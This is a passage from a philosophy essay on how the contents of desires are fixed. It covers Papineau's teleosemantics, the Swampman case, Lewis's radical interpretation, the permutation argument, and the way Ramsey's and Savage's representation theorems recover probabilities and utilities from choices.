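Papineau assigns contents to desires first and beliefs second, because beliefs have no results of their own. A belief's purpose is to help fulfil whatever desires it acts with, so once selection history has fixed the contents of those desires, Papineau can use Whyte's success principle for beliefs. If history fixes the contents of all desires, Chandler's dilemma does not arise, because we know whether Joan wanted to give Sam real chocolate or only something that tasted of it before we ask what would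 make her belief about the gold box true.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which raises the question of whether the theory implies that descendants are all anyone wants. Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, a Spanish translation of a 1998 paper, answers by imagining "super-brains", creatures whose only aim is to reproduce. A super-brain would seek ice cream only as long as it thought that ice cream helped it reproduce, whereas people go on drinking beer after they learn that it does nothing for their reproductive success. Working out which act would leave the most descendants would be too hard for us, so selection has given us more immediate goals, such as food and warmth, that were usually correlated with having descendants.

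### A useful false belief

On this theory, a belief has to be true to serve its purpose, but some beliefs seem to serve theirs by being false. A soldier who can't avoid a battle, and is likely to be injured in it, may do better if he believes he will be safe, because he won't flinch. Natural selection may therefore have given people a tendency to believe they will be safe before a fight, whatever the evidence. The theory then seems to imply that the soldier's belief is true in many cases where he is about to be injured, because he is biologically supposed to have it in those cases.

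Papineau replies that such a belief has two purposes, as things in biology often do. Large earlobes, for instance, can help with both hearing and temperature control. The belief's normal purpose, which it shares with every other belief, is to guide acts so that they fulfil the agent's desires. Its special purpose is to stop the soldier flinching. Only the normal purpose fixes what would make the belief true. In Papineau's example, Cuthbert Coward would much rather stay unscathed than win. Someone persuades him that he won't be hurt, so he joins the battle and is hurt. The belief has served its special purpose, because he fought. But he did not get what he wanted, and would have got it only if the belief had been true.

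The special purpose depends on the normal one, so the distinction is more than a device for saving the theory. The belief gets Cuthbert to fight only by working with his desires in the way beliefs normally do. He wants to stay unhurt and acts as if he will. An observer who saw him charge but didn't know about his false belief would probably conclude that he cared more about victory than about his own safety.

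Desires may need a similar distinction, but it is harder to draw. Suppose selection favoured kittens that chase leaves because chasing made them better hunters, whether or not they caught the leaves. The theory seems to imply that a kitten wants practice, when it obviously wants the leaf. We could call practice a special purpose of the desire, but we would still have to identify its normal purpose. The normal purpose of a belief is to help fulfil desires, and we can't identify a desire's normal purpose that way unless we already know what would fulfil it. A defender could reply that the kitten has the ordinary feline desire to catch small moving things, which selection favoured because it led to meals, and that practice is a further benefit. That is plausible for kittens, but other cases would need separate arguments.

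### Sweetness, calories and survival

When a desire succeeds, one useful effect leads to another, and selection favoured the desire for all of them. Neander found the same problem throughout biology. In her example, a trait of a mountain antelope changes its haemoglobin, which lets its blood take up more oxygen. The antelope can then live higher up, where it finds more food and has more young. Neander accepts that all of these effects are functions of the trait. But if the blood takes up no more oxygen than before, the cause may be a fault in the lungs. We can be sure that the trait itself has failed only if the haemoglobin is unchanged, so changing the haemoglobin is the function specific to that trait.

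Papineau applies this test to the desire for food. You lift a spoon to your mouth, food reaches your stomach, you digest it, you stay healthy, you survive and you reproduce. The early effects depend on your beliefs, because if you had thought the food was in a cupboard, the same desire would have made you walk across the room. The late effects depend on other organs. If you can't digest the food, the fault is in your stomach, and the desire has still performed its function. By this test, the desire is for food in the stomach.

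The test correctly excludes survival and reproduction, since nobody thinks that Joan's desire for chocolate is unfulfilled until she has children. It is less precise about the middle of the chain. Food reaches the stomach only if the throat works. In his later account of frogs, Papineau treats swallowing as the job of a separate mechanism, and concludes that the system for catching prey has the specific function of catching flying insects, whatever happens to them next. By the same reasoning, a desire for food would be a desire for food in the mouth.

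Sweetness and calories are harder to separate, because they come in the same mouthful. Jerry Fodor originally used the frog as an example of this kind of difficulty. A frog shoots out its tongue at any small, black, moving thing, and most such things where its ancestors lived were flies. Fodor argued that selection can't settle whether the state in the frog's brain is about flies or about small black things. Ruth Millikan answered that we should look at how the frog uses the state. Catching specks of dirt never did a frog any good, so she concluded that the state is about food. Neander concluded that it is about small black things, since a frog can snap at a speck without anything being wrong with it.

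Their disagreement carries over to desires. Suppose Joan wants something sweet and eats a candy made with artificial sweetener. By Millikan's reasoning, sweetness without calories never helped anyone's ancestors, so Joan wanted calories and didn't get them. By Neander's reasoning, nothing in Joan has malfunctioned, so she wanted sweetness and got it.

Papineau also suggests that the purpose peculiar to a desire is the result it makes us pursue whether or not we think that result will lead to anything else. If Joan keeps choosing the sweets after reading that they contain no calories, this suggests that she wants sweetness. The test is sensible, but it relies on what Joan believes, and the theory was supposed to settle the contents of desires before those of beliefs. It also relies on what she would do now rather than on what happened to her ancestors.

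Bergman argues in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that defenders of the theory could accept some indeterminacy as real, much as we accept that some words are vague. Papineau once took this view of the frog, but later decided that its brain state was about flying insects. It is quite believable that there is no fact about whether a baby who likes sugar water wants the taste or the energy, but less believable that there is no such fact about an adult who reads labels and cares what they say.

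### A painting nobody has wanted before

Suppose Joan sees a new painting in a gallery window and wants to own it. None of her ancestors ever wanted that painting, so natural selection can't have favoured the desire because of its effects. But Papineau never required desires to be innate, because learning is also a form of selection. If a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because pressing has brought it food, then getting food is the purpose of the pressing.

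Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe how this might work in the brain. They imagine a rat in new surroundings where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Only eating red things brings a reward, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat, because that is why it survived.

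The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objected that nothing in such a process reproduces. If survival alone could create functions, hardness would be a function of the rocks on a beach that erode more slowly than the others. Garson and Papineau reply that connections in the brain compete, so the success of one affects whether another survives, whereas the hardness of one rock doesn't affect how long another lasts. This seems a good enough reason to treat the two cases differently.

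Selection by learning is close to what Dretske and Whyte appealed to, but it depends on what has actually reinforced the agent's acts, which helps with the imitation cherries. If real cherries reinforced Joan's visits to the market, she desires real cherries, even if she would now be just as happy with imitations. We don't need to ask what she would want if her palate were perfect. But the theory also has the awkward implication that a child who has only ever eaten imitations desires imitations, even if she believes that what she is eating grew on a tree.

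Learning can also create purposes that serve no biological need. The brain normally releases dopamine after an unexpected reward, and this probably strengthens the connections that led to it. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine cause the release directly. According to Garson and Papineau, an addict's behaviour comes to have the function of getting the drug. But they also say that this "rogue" process selects for the release of dopamine itself. So there are again two candidates for what the addict wants, both on one causal chain, and it's unclear why the addict should count as wanting cocaine rather than dopamine.

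None of this accounts for Joan's desire to own the painting, which has never got her the painting. Millikan's notion of a derived function is more promising. Selection has given chameleons a mechanism for matching their skin to whatever is behind them. When a chameleon sits on a branch of a brown that no chameleon has met before, its skin has the function of matching that brown. Papineau thinks the same can be true of thoughts put together from simpler concepts, such as the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before him. Joan's desire could likewise combine her concept of the painting with a general capacity to want to own things. This account would also allow for an inventor's desire for a perpetual motion machine.

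This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it changes the order of explanation. The branch settles which colour the chameleon's skin should match, whereas the object of Joan's desire depends on her concept of the painting, which she also uses in her beliefs. We therefore have to know what the concept is about before we can say what she wants. Garson and Papineau mention a proposal of Millikan's that might explain how concepts get their content. On this proposal, the mind keeps a mechanism for recognising a thing if it produces consistent judgements, and otherwise changes or drops it. Someone who took candyfloss and fibreglass insulation for the same stuff would soon judge that it was both sweet and not sweet. A concept could get its content in this way without having helped to fulfil any desire, but then the theory would no longer start with desires alone.

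### A duplicate formed by chance

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of a human being, which philosophers call Swampman. Suppose it is a replica of Joan. It walks to the nearest fridge, takes out some chocolate and eats it, just as she would. But no selection process has shaped any state of its brain, so Papineau's theory implies that it doesn't want chocolate, or anything else. On Whyte's theory, the replica can want chocolate, like the man who is five minutes old.

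One reply is to accept the consequence. Biologists overturned the common belief that whales are fish, and a good theory of desire may also overturn a few ordinary judgements. Papineau now gives a different reply. He takes the theory to describe what desires in the actual world consist in, much as chemistry describes water as H₂O. We can imagine a watery liquid with a different composition without refuting chemistry, and we can imagine a Swampman without refuting a theory about actual agents, all of whom have a history of selection. Papineau grants that if a Swampman really existed, the theory would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing the case as fictitious does not work, and recasts the objection so that it involves only real organisms.

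Papineau argues that the brain states of people who want ice cream presumably differ a good deal, yet all lead to ice cream when those people have true beliefs. This would be an incredible coincidence unless selection had favoured the states for that result. The argument gives a good reason to think that selection produced our desires, but a critic can accept that and still deny that a state's history makes it a desire for ice cream.

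Papineau answers this critic with a comparison to watches. We could call anything that keeps time a watch, whatever its origin, but he thinks we would gain nothing, because people designed all actual watches and to understand one we have to ask what its maker meant the parts to do. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because if lightning did produce a working watch, we could still tell the time by it. Likewise, we could predict what the replica of Joan would do next by supposing that it wanted chocolate. And if learning creates purposes, the replica would acquire the desire only after a few successful trips to the fridge, so it would want chocolate on its tenth trip but not on its first, even if it behaved the same way on both.

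### The woman in the park

Two agents can have the same dispositions and different desires even when selection shaped both of them. Papineau considers a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that isn't H₂O but looks and behaves like it. Selection favoured our desire for water because it led our ancestors to H₂O. It can't have favoured the desires of creatures on that planet for the same reason, so they want something else, even if they drink exactly as we do.

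A more everyday example is a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park without knowing why. She may go for the flowers or for the restful atmosphere, and everything we ordinarily know about people may not settle which. Papineau holds that there is still a fact about what she wants, namely whichever earlier effect of the desire caused it to persist.

Now imagine two such women who are physically identical. The flowers kept one coming back, and the quiet kept the other. According to the theory, they want different things, although nothing either does from now on could show which is which. This is hard to accept if both would keep visiting a quiet spot without flowers and neither would visit a noisy one full of them. It seems more natural to say that both want quiet, whatever first brought them there. Papineau could reply that such cases are rare, because what has rewarded people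 in the past usually affects what they go on to do. If so, behaviour is good evidence of desire even on his theory, because it is evidence of the history that determines the desire's content.

An observer who accepts this theory therefore has to know about an agent's history as well as what the agent does and would do. For hunger, she can rely on the history of the species, which is much the same for everyone. For the woman's visits to the park, the observer would have to find out what happened on earlier visits, which the woman herself may not remember.

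## Why must beliefs and desires be attributed together?

Suppose an observer who knows nothing about Joan's past sees her walk up to two doors. There is tea behind one and coffee behind the other, and she takes the left door. She may want tea and believe that the tea is on the left, or want coffee and believe that the coffee is on the left. The observer could work out her desire or her belief if he knew the other, but he cannot work out either from her choice of door alone.

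Watching her for longer would not settle whether she wants tea or coffee. Say she finds tea behind the door and drinks it contentedly. An observer who thinks she wanted coffee can suppose that she mistakes the tea for coffee. If she sees someone move the tea to the other room and then takes the right door, he can suppose that she thinks she saw the coffee move. If she remarks that the tea is good, he can suppose that by "tea" she means coffee. His account becomes more and more ridiculous, but it fits her movements as well as the sensible account does, as long as he swaps tea and coffee in everything he takes her to believe and want.

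### The permutation argument

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. According to his definitions, quoted in Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to fulfil one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Whyte's two success principles form the same sort of pair. Papineau compares relying on such a pair to solving one equation with two unknowns, because both principles express the single requirement that acts based on true beliefs fulfil the desires behind them.

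Papineau and Stalnaker both argued in 1984 that this requirement can't single out one attribution. If an attribution meets it, so does any other that rearranges what the beliefs and desires are about, provided the rearrangement is the same for both.

A little set theory makes the reason clear. Let B be the set of possible situations in which Joan's beliefs about the rooms are true, A the set in which she takes the left door, and D the set in which she gets what she wants. The requirement is that every situation in both B and A is also in D:

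B ∩ A ⊆ D

Now match each situation with one that is just like it except that tea and coffee have changed places, and let p be the operation of replacing every situation with its partner. Joan takes the left door in a situation if and only if she takes it in the partner, so p(A) = A. It follows that

p(B) ∩ A = p(B ∩ A) ⊆ p(D)

If B contains the situations in which the tea is on the left and D contains those in which she gets tea, then p(B) contains the situations in which the coffee is on the left and p(D) contains those in which she gets coffee. The second attribution therefore also meets the requirement. So would an attribution produced by any other one-to-one rearrangement of the possibilities that leaves her acts unchanged.

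Some permutations are harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example from Donald Davidson, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpreted someone's desires in this way, the same states of affairs would fulfil them. Exchanging tea and coffee, however, changes what would fulfil Joan's desire, so it is a problem for a theory of content.

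Behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires, so to infer either from it we need more information about at least one of them. Papineau gets this information from selection, which fixes what desires are for, and Stalnaker gets it from the causes of beliefs. On Stalnaker's account, Joan's belief that the tea is on the left is a state that she is in, under optimal conditions, only if and because the tea is on the left. Once we know what she believes, we can infer what she wants from her choice of door. This would rule out the coffee story, but Stalnaker has to say which conditions are optimal without mentioning content, and Whyte's attempt to do that for "normal" conditions faced problems.

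### Solving for Karl

David Lewis placed constraints on beliefs and desires together. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what his particles are doing, his physical history and what would happen to him in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how physical facts *determine* mental ones, not how anyone could discover the mental facts in practice.

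Lewis proposes six principles that a solution should satisfy, at least approximately:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes to speech fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules yields the meanings of his sentences |
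| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours |

Only Charity and Rationalization do much to determine what Karl wants. The other four mainly connect his attitudes to his language, and Lewis admits he does not know how to state a version of Manifestation for desires. Lewis favours first working out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from Charity and Rationalization, treating his speech like any other behaviour, and then working out what his words mean.

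Rationalization applies to behaviour described in physical terms, such as Karl's arm going up. Of the things Karl could do, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. The expected utility of an act is the average value to him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. This principle is similar to Papineau's single equation but more precise, and it also fails to settle which belief and desire the agent has. Joan's choice of the left door maximises expected utility whether she wants tea and expects it there or wants coffee and expects coffee there.

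The principle of charity is meant to settle which beliefs and desires we should attribute to Karl. A crude version would give him our own, but Lewis prefers one that allows for differences in life history. On his version, a single way of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. The match is only rough because upbringing can change a person's values too; Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

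If Joan saw someone carry the tea into the left-hand room, anyone in her place would believe that it was there, so by Charity she does too. By Rationalization, she then wants tea. This inference relies on Charity about her beliefs, which depends on her having had evidence about the rooms. Charity about her *values* doesn't help, since either drink would be a normal thing to want.

Davidson's method starts from which sentences a speaker holds true and when. For example, the interpreter knows that she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. What she holds true depends on both what she means and what she believes, so there are again two unknowns. Davidson uses charity to settle the beliefs. If we assume that she believes it is raining when it plainly is, we can infer that "Es regnet" means that it is raining.

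In Lewis's reconstruction of this method, the interpreter starts with a tentative guess at Karl's beliefs and desires, based on Charity. She revises the beliefs in light of what he says, and only then uses them, together with his behaviour, to revise the desires. Lewis objects that this ignores what non-linguistic behaviour can reveal about beliefs. The method is also of little use for owls and infants, because they don't hold any sentences true.

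### Why being rational is not enough

Demanding more rationality of an agent doesn't seem to remove the need for Charity. Pautz gives an example in a review of J. Robert G. Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). An enemy throws a rock at Sally and she moves out of its path. The obvious explanation is that she saw it coming and didn't want it to hit her. But she might instead have believed that the rock was flying away from her, wanted it to hit and hurt her, and believed that moving would magically make it turn round. Given those beliefs and desires, moving would also have been sensible.

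We can produce such explanations by pairing any belief about what an act will lead to, however strange, with a desire for that result. Joan may have taken the left door because she wanted a saucer of mud for its own sake and thought there was one in the room. Consistency doesn't rule this out, because a person can consistently want mud.

A more elaborate example shows that the strange beliefs need not conflict with anything the agent has seen. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops it from a sketch by Lewis. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on one end of a seesaw and hits the other end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. We would normally say that he prefers being rich to being poor and believes the world is much as we take it to be. Suppose instead that he believes things behave normally only in a bubble extending a few hundred miles around him, and that he prefers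 being rich in a world like that to being poor in one. He doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal world, but he is sure that he isn't in one.

This is another permutation, which swaps normal worlds for bubble worlds in both Karl's beliefs and his desires. Everything he perceives and does is inside the bubble, so his evidence and his choices fit both accounts. Williams found that Lewis's sketch works on one theory of rational choice but not on the one Lewis held, and looked for ways to generalise the sketch.

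Lewis's later work added to the constraints. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, divides them into principles of fit, which match contents to the causes and effects of mental states, and principles of humanity, which favour some contents over others. Three kinds of humanity principle appear in Lewis's writings:

- Some basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud for its own sake, are unintelligible, so we should avoid attributing them.
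- Some hypotheses are implausible before any evidence comes in, so we shouldn't interpret people as starting out confident of them. The bubble is presumably one of these.
- Some properties are too contrived to be what a person thinks about. Lewis's example is a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

The last principle relies on a distinction between natural properties, which things share because they are really alike, and artificial ones. Being green is fairly natural, but being "grue" (green if examined by a certain date and blue otherwise) is not. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains that Lewis used this distinction to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if its words can refer to arbitrary collections of things. When someone proposes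 a further constraint on what words refer to, Putnam replies that it is just more theory, whose words also need interpreting.

Lewis answered that a correct interpretation has to conform to the naturalness constraint, even if the person we are interpreting has never heard of it. Stalnaker finds this answer wholly persuasive, and it seems right. Joan can want tea rather than some contrived mixture of tea and coffee without having an opinion about which properties are natural. But naturalness can't settle whether she wanted tea or coffee, because neither is more natural than the other. Elliott regards naturalness as only one of several constraints, and not an especially essential one, though commentators have written a great deal about it.

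These principles are presumptions that evidence can outweigh. If someone repeatedly paid large sums for saucers of mud, made no use of them and was plainly delighted to have them, it would be perverse to insist that he wanted something else.

Another question is why Joan's desires should depend on what *we* find intelligible. Lewis replies that the principles belong to the common-sense psychology that gives "belief" and "desire" their meaning. This explains why an interpreter may use them, but it is less convincing for a non-human agent such as an owl.

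### What Lewis's theory was

Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour, and he came to think that his 1974 paper was too behaviouristic. Elliott argues that Lewis's considered view was not the one often attributed to him, that having certain beliefs and desires is just behaving in a way that they would best rationalise, given one's evidence. Folk psychology describes what beliefs and desires typically do, and it treats people as only fairly rational, so the theory doesn't require the interpreter to interpret Karl as being as rational as possible.

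"Typically" means typically in Karl's kind. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compares people to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number stored in register 17. One calculator has a defect that gives this state unusual effects, but we would still say that the number is stored there. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in people generally, even if an observer who considered only Karl would never attribute that desire to him.

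Elliott also criticises treating Charity and Rationalization as separate tests, one checking beliefs against the evidence and the other checking acts against beliefs and desires. Used separately, both tests would overlook what Karl would have done if he had seen something different. Someone can be afraid of clowns because the sight of a red nose would make him run, even if he never meets a clown. The beliefs and desires we attribute to him now must therefore make sense of how he would respond to many possible courses of experience.

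On Lewis's fuller account, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for being the experience of seeing something round, provided it also has suitable effects on belief. In the example of the two doors, if tea typically causes people to be in the state Joan is in when she looks at the tea, that state is a poor candidate for an experience of coffee. The observer can't avoid this problem by swapping tea and coffee in the mental states attributed to everyone, because tea would still cause the state. Only the principles of humanity count against the bubble interpretation, since Karl's experiences have the same causes in a normal world as inside a bubble.

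### Can rationality fix content?

Williams (2021), in a précis of *The Metaphysics of Representation*, presents a three-layer theory of representation. Perceptions and intentions get their content from biological functions, much as a thermostat's sensor represents the temperature. Beliefs and desires form the second layer, and the correct interpretation of them is the one that makes the agent most rational. Language then gets its content from thought by convention. Williams doesn't extend the biological account to desires, because someone who wants world peace and doesn't get it need not be malfunctioning.

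Williams uses "rational" to mean responsive to reasons as well as consistent. Sally has reason to believe that the rock is coming and to want to avoid pain, which rules out the perverse account of why she moved. But the theory doesn't complete the naturalist's project, because it explains what people want partly in terms of facts about what justifies beliefs and actions, and it leaves those facts unexplained. Pautz also points out that Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs, and suggests that experiences such as pain might provide some reasons for desires.

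In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that no theory can work if it says the correct attribution of beliefs and desires is the one that makes an agent most rational, given the agent's sensory evidence and dispositions to act. Their argument depends on whether the same evidence can justify more than one set of beliefs.

Suppose Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and his evidence permits him either to believe that the next one will be green or to suspend judgement. Imagine a bold Karl who believes it and a cautious Karl who suspends judgement. Both go looking for the next emerald, and both like green and blue emeralds equally. The bold Karl is after a green emerald, while the cautious Karl is drawn partly by the chance of a blue one. Buchanan and Dogramaci think that the two could be disposed to do exactly the same things, in which case neither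 evidence nor action accounts for the difference in their beliefs and desires.

This example is not entirely convincing. If the two Karls shared all their desires, including a desire for money, some bet on the colour of the next emerald should tempt the bold one but not the cautious one. Buchanan and Dogramaci avoid this problem with a more general argument. Whichever permitted belief we attribute to Karl, we can make sense of his acts by adjusting the desires we attribute to him, and hardly any desires about emeralds are irrational in themselves.

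Suppose that the evidence justifies only one set of beliefs. We can attribute those beliefs to Karl and then choose whatever desires would make his acts sensible. Karl and nearly everyone else will then count as perfectly rational, which is absurd. To avoid this, a defender would need a long list of desires that are irrational whatever else one believes or does. The desire for a saucer of mud is only one candidate, and Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that even this desire is irrational.

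This is a serious objection to the claim they state, but it has less force against the theory Elliott finds in Lewis. If Karl is in a state that, in people generally, is a fear of flying, then he has that fear even if his evidence gives him no reason for it and we could find a more flattering explanation of why he takes the train. The bold and cautious Karls could also differ because they are in different inner states, each of which plays its usual role in other people.

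That defence has an implausible consequence, as Pautz shows in a criticism of Williams, who also assigns contents to repeatable inner states. Suppose that a certain state has always been Sally's belief that a lion is present. One day, through some oddity in her brain, a pebble causes that state, and the state makes her reach for the pebble. The theory implies that she briefly believes there is a lion in front of her, though nothing in her experience or behaviour suggests it. Most of us would rather say that she believes there is a pebble. It is much harder to accept that a person has a belief or desire with none of its usual effects than that a faulty calculator has a number stored in it.

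### Not knowing and there being no fact

People often move from underdetermination, the claim that we can't tell from the evidence which attribution is right, to indeterminacy, the claim that there is no fact about which is right.

W. V. O. Quine held that rival translations of a foreign language could fit everything its speakers were disposed to say, and concluded that no translation was uniquely correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves room for rival theories in every science, yet nobody concludes that the sciences have no facts to describe. Quine answered that the choice between translations would remain open even after we had settled on a theory of nature, and with it all the physical facts. As a physicalist, he thought that if those facts didn't decide between two translations, there was no fact about which was correct.

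The permutation argument alone shows only that Joan's behaviour fits more than one combination of belief and desire. The conclusion that there is no fact about whether she wanted tea requires a further premise, that nothing except her behaviour could make one combination right. Papineau would reject that premise by appealing to her history, Stalnaker by appealing to what causes her beliefs, and Lewis by appealing to her inner states and their role in people generally. An observer in the corridor who can't see any of these things doesn't know what she wants, but that is no reason to think there is no fact about it.

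Karl's interpreter, by contrast, already knows all the physical facts, so if two attributions still do equally well, the tie isn't due to a lack of evidence. Lewis assumes that the physical facts determine the mental ones as far as anything does, so nothing else could settle which attribution is correct, and the tie is a case of indeterminacy. He accepts that there is some indeterminacy. For example, no attribution may perfectly fit the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and several imperfect ones may be equally good. Lewis later suggested that in such cases we could attribute only what the best interpretations agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns.

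Davidson thought indeterminacy didn't threaten the reality of meaning, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales. The comparison suits the example of Rome, where both interpretations give the sentence the same truth condition, but not the example of the two doors. 68°F and 20°C are the same temperature, whereas a cup of tea would fulfil only one of the two desires the observer might attribute to Joan.

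Lewis refused to accept that two attributions could satisfy every constraint perfectly yet differ about what someone believes or wants. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Lewis calls this a declaration of faith, but it is reasonable in Joan's case, because we are surer that wanting tea differs from wanting coffee than we are of any philosopher's list of principles. It is less reasonable in the case of the baby who likes sugar water. Wanting the taste and wanting the energy might both fit perfectly there, because the baby's desire is less specific than either.

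## Can a pattern of choices fix both probabilities and utilities?

An observer who sees Joan take the left door cannot tell whether she wants tea and expects to find it there or wants coffee and expects coffee. Decision theorists face the same problem with bets. They measure how strongly an agent believes something by a probability and how much she wants it by a utility. She may accept a bet because she thinks she will probably win or because she badly wants the prize. Yet several decision theorists have proved that a rich enough pattern of preferences between bets determines both numbers. If these representation theorems do what they seem to, Lewis's interpreter could learn what Karl believes and wants from his choices alone, without any principle of charity.

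### Ramsey's method of measurement

Frank Ramsey described the first such method in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He assumed that people come close to maximising expected utility when they reflect on what they prefer, and inferred their beliefs and desires from their preferences. Ramsey seldom gave reasons for his steps, but *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs them.

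Suppose Joan would rather go to a concert than see a film. Ramsey first needs a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself, which he calls ethically neutral. Let N be the proposition that a coin in a sealed box is showing heads. We offer her two bets:

- the concert if N is true, and the film if it is false
- the film if N is true, and the concert if it is false

If p is her probability for N, and c and f are the utilities of the concert and the film, she is indifferent between the bets only if

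pc + (1 − p)f = pf + (1 − p)c

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(c − f) = 0. Since she prefers the concert, c and f differ, so p must be 1/2. We now know how strongly she believes N without knowing how much she likes either outing.

We can now use N to scale her utilities. We can call the film 0 and the concert 100, much as we choose two fixed points for a thermometer. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed dinner and a bet that gives her the concert if N is true and the film if not, the dinner is worth 50. Something halfway between the dinner and the film is worth 25, and so on. In general, she will be indifferent between "A if N, otherwise D" and "B if N, otherwise C" exactly when A's utility exceeds B's by as much as C's exceeds D's.

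Once we have the utilities, we can measure her other beliefs. Suppose a concert on a wet evening is worth 100 to her and a film on a dry one is worth 0. She is indifferent between a certain outing worth 30 and a bet that gives her the concert if it rains and the film if it stays dry. Her probability for rain is then 0.3. If H is the better prize, L the worse one and M the certain outcome that she ranks equal to the bet, the formula is

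probability = (u(M) − u(L)) / (u(H) − u(L))

The weather has to be part of the prizes because Joan may care about rain for its own sake. N had to be neutral for the same reason. In Elliott's example, the prizes are a puppy and a kitten, and the bets depend on whether puppies spread disease and kittens don't. If that is true, a puppy is a worse prize, so her indifference between the two bets would no longer show that she gives the proposition a probability of 1/2.

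A proposition is neutral in Ramsey's sense if two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good. Philosophers dispute whether any proposition meets this condition. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that he doesn't care whether Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head, but would care in a world where he had bet on it. Elliott answers that the two worlds must be alike in everything else, including what Sobel wins. The more serious difficulty is that Ramsey relied on logical atomism to make sense of worlds that differ in only one respect. Few philosophers now accept that theory, which holds that the world is built from simple, independent facts. Elliott proves theorems in the same style without using neutral propositions, so the difficulty is specific to Ramsey's version of the approach.

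A different difficulty matters more for interpretation. Ramsey imagined persuading the subject that we had the power of the Almighty and could give her any world we offered. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that this would drastically change the beliefs we were trying to measure. Richard Bradley suggests asking her to choose *as if* the offers were real, which may work with Joan, but only because she understands the request. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) note in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that Davidson rejected Ramsey's method for radical interpretation on similar grounds. We have to describe the bets in words, and the interpreter doesn't at first know what the agent's words mean.

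### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage published the best-known representation theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage separates states of the world, which the agent can't control, from outcomes, which are what she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Strolling without an umbrella, for example, leads to a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't.

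Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one probability function over the states and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Four of the axioms do most of the work:

- She can rank all the acts, without going round in circles.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some state, it makes no difference to her preference between them what that outcome is. (This is the sure-thing principle.)
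- If she prefers one outcome to another, she would still prefer it on learning which state is actual.
- If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on a train being late, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too.

The remaining axioms require that she prefer at least one option to another, and that she can divide the states so finely that adding a terrible outcome in any one part never reverses a strict preference. Given these axioms, Savage can say that she thinks rain is more likely than a late train if she would rather bet on rain.

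The theorem requires her to have preferences between *all* assignments of outcomes to states, including a "constant act" that gives her a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. Gaifman and Liu (2018) showed in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many, because each would have to produce the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and it is hard to see what such an act could be.

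### Rain, chocolates and probability times utility

Even if Joan satisfied every one of Savage's axioms, her bets would not settle what she believes. Suppose she is indifferent between getting a box of chocolates if it rains tomorrow and getting the same box if it is dry. The obvious conclusion is that she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2. But she may think the probability is only 1/3 and value the chocolates twice as much in the rain, when she will be stuck indoors. If getting nothing is worth 0 to her in either kind of weather, the numbers might be as follows:

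| | Probability of rain | Value of chocolates if it rains | Value if it is dry | Value of the bet on rain | Value of the bet on dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 1/2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second interpretation | 1/3 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

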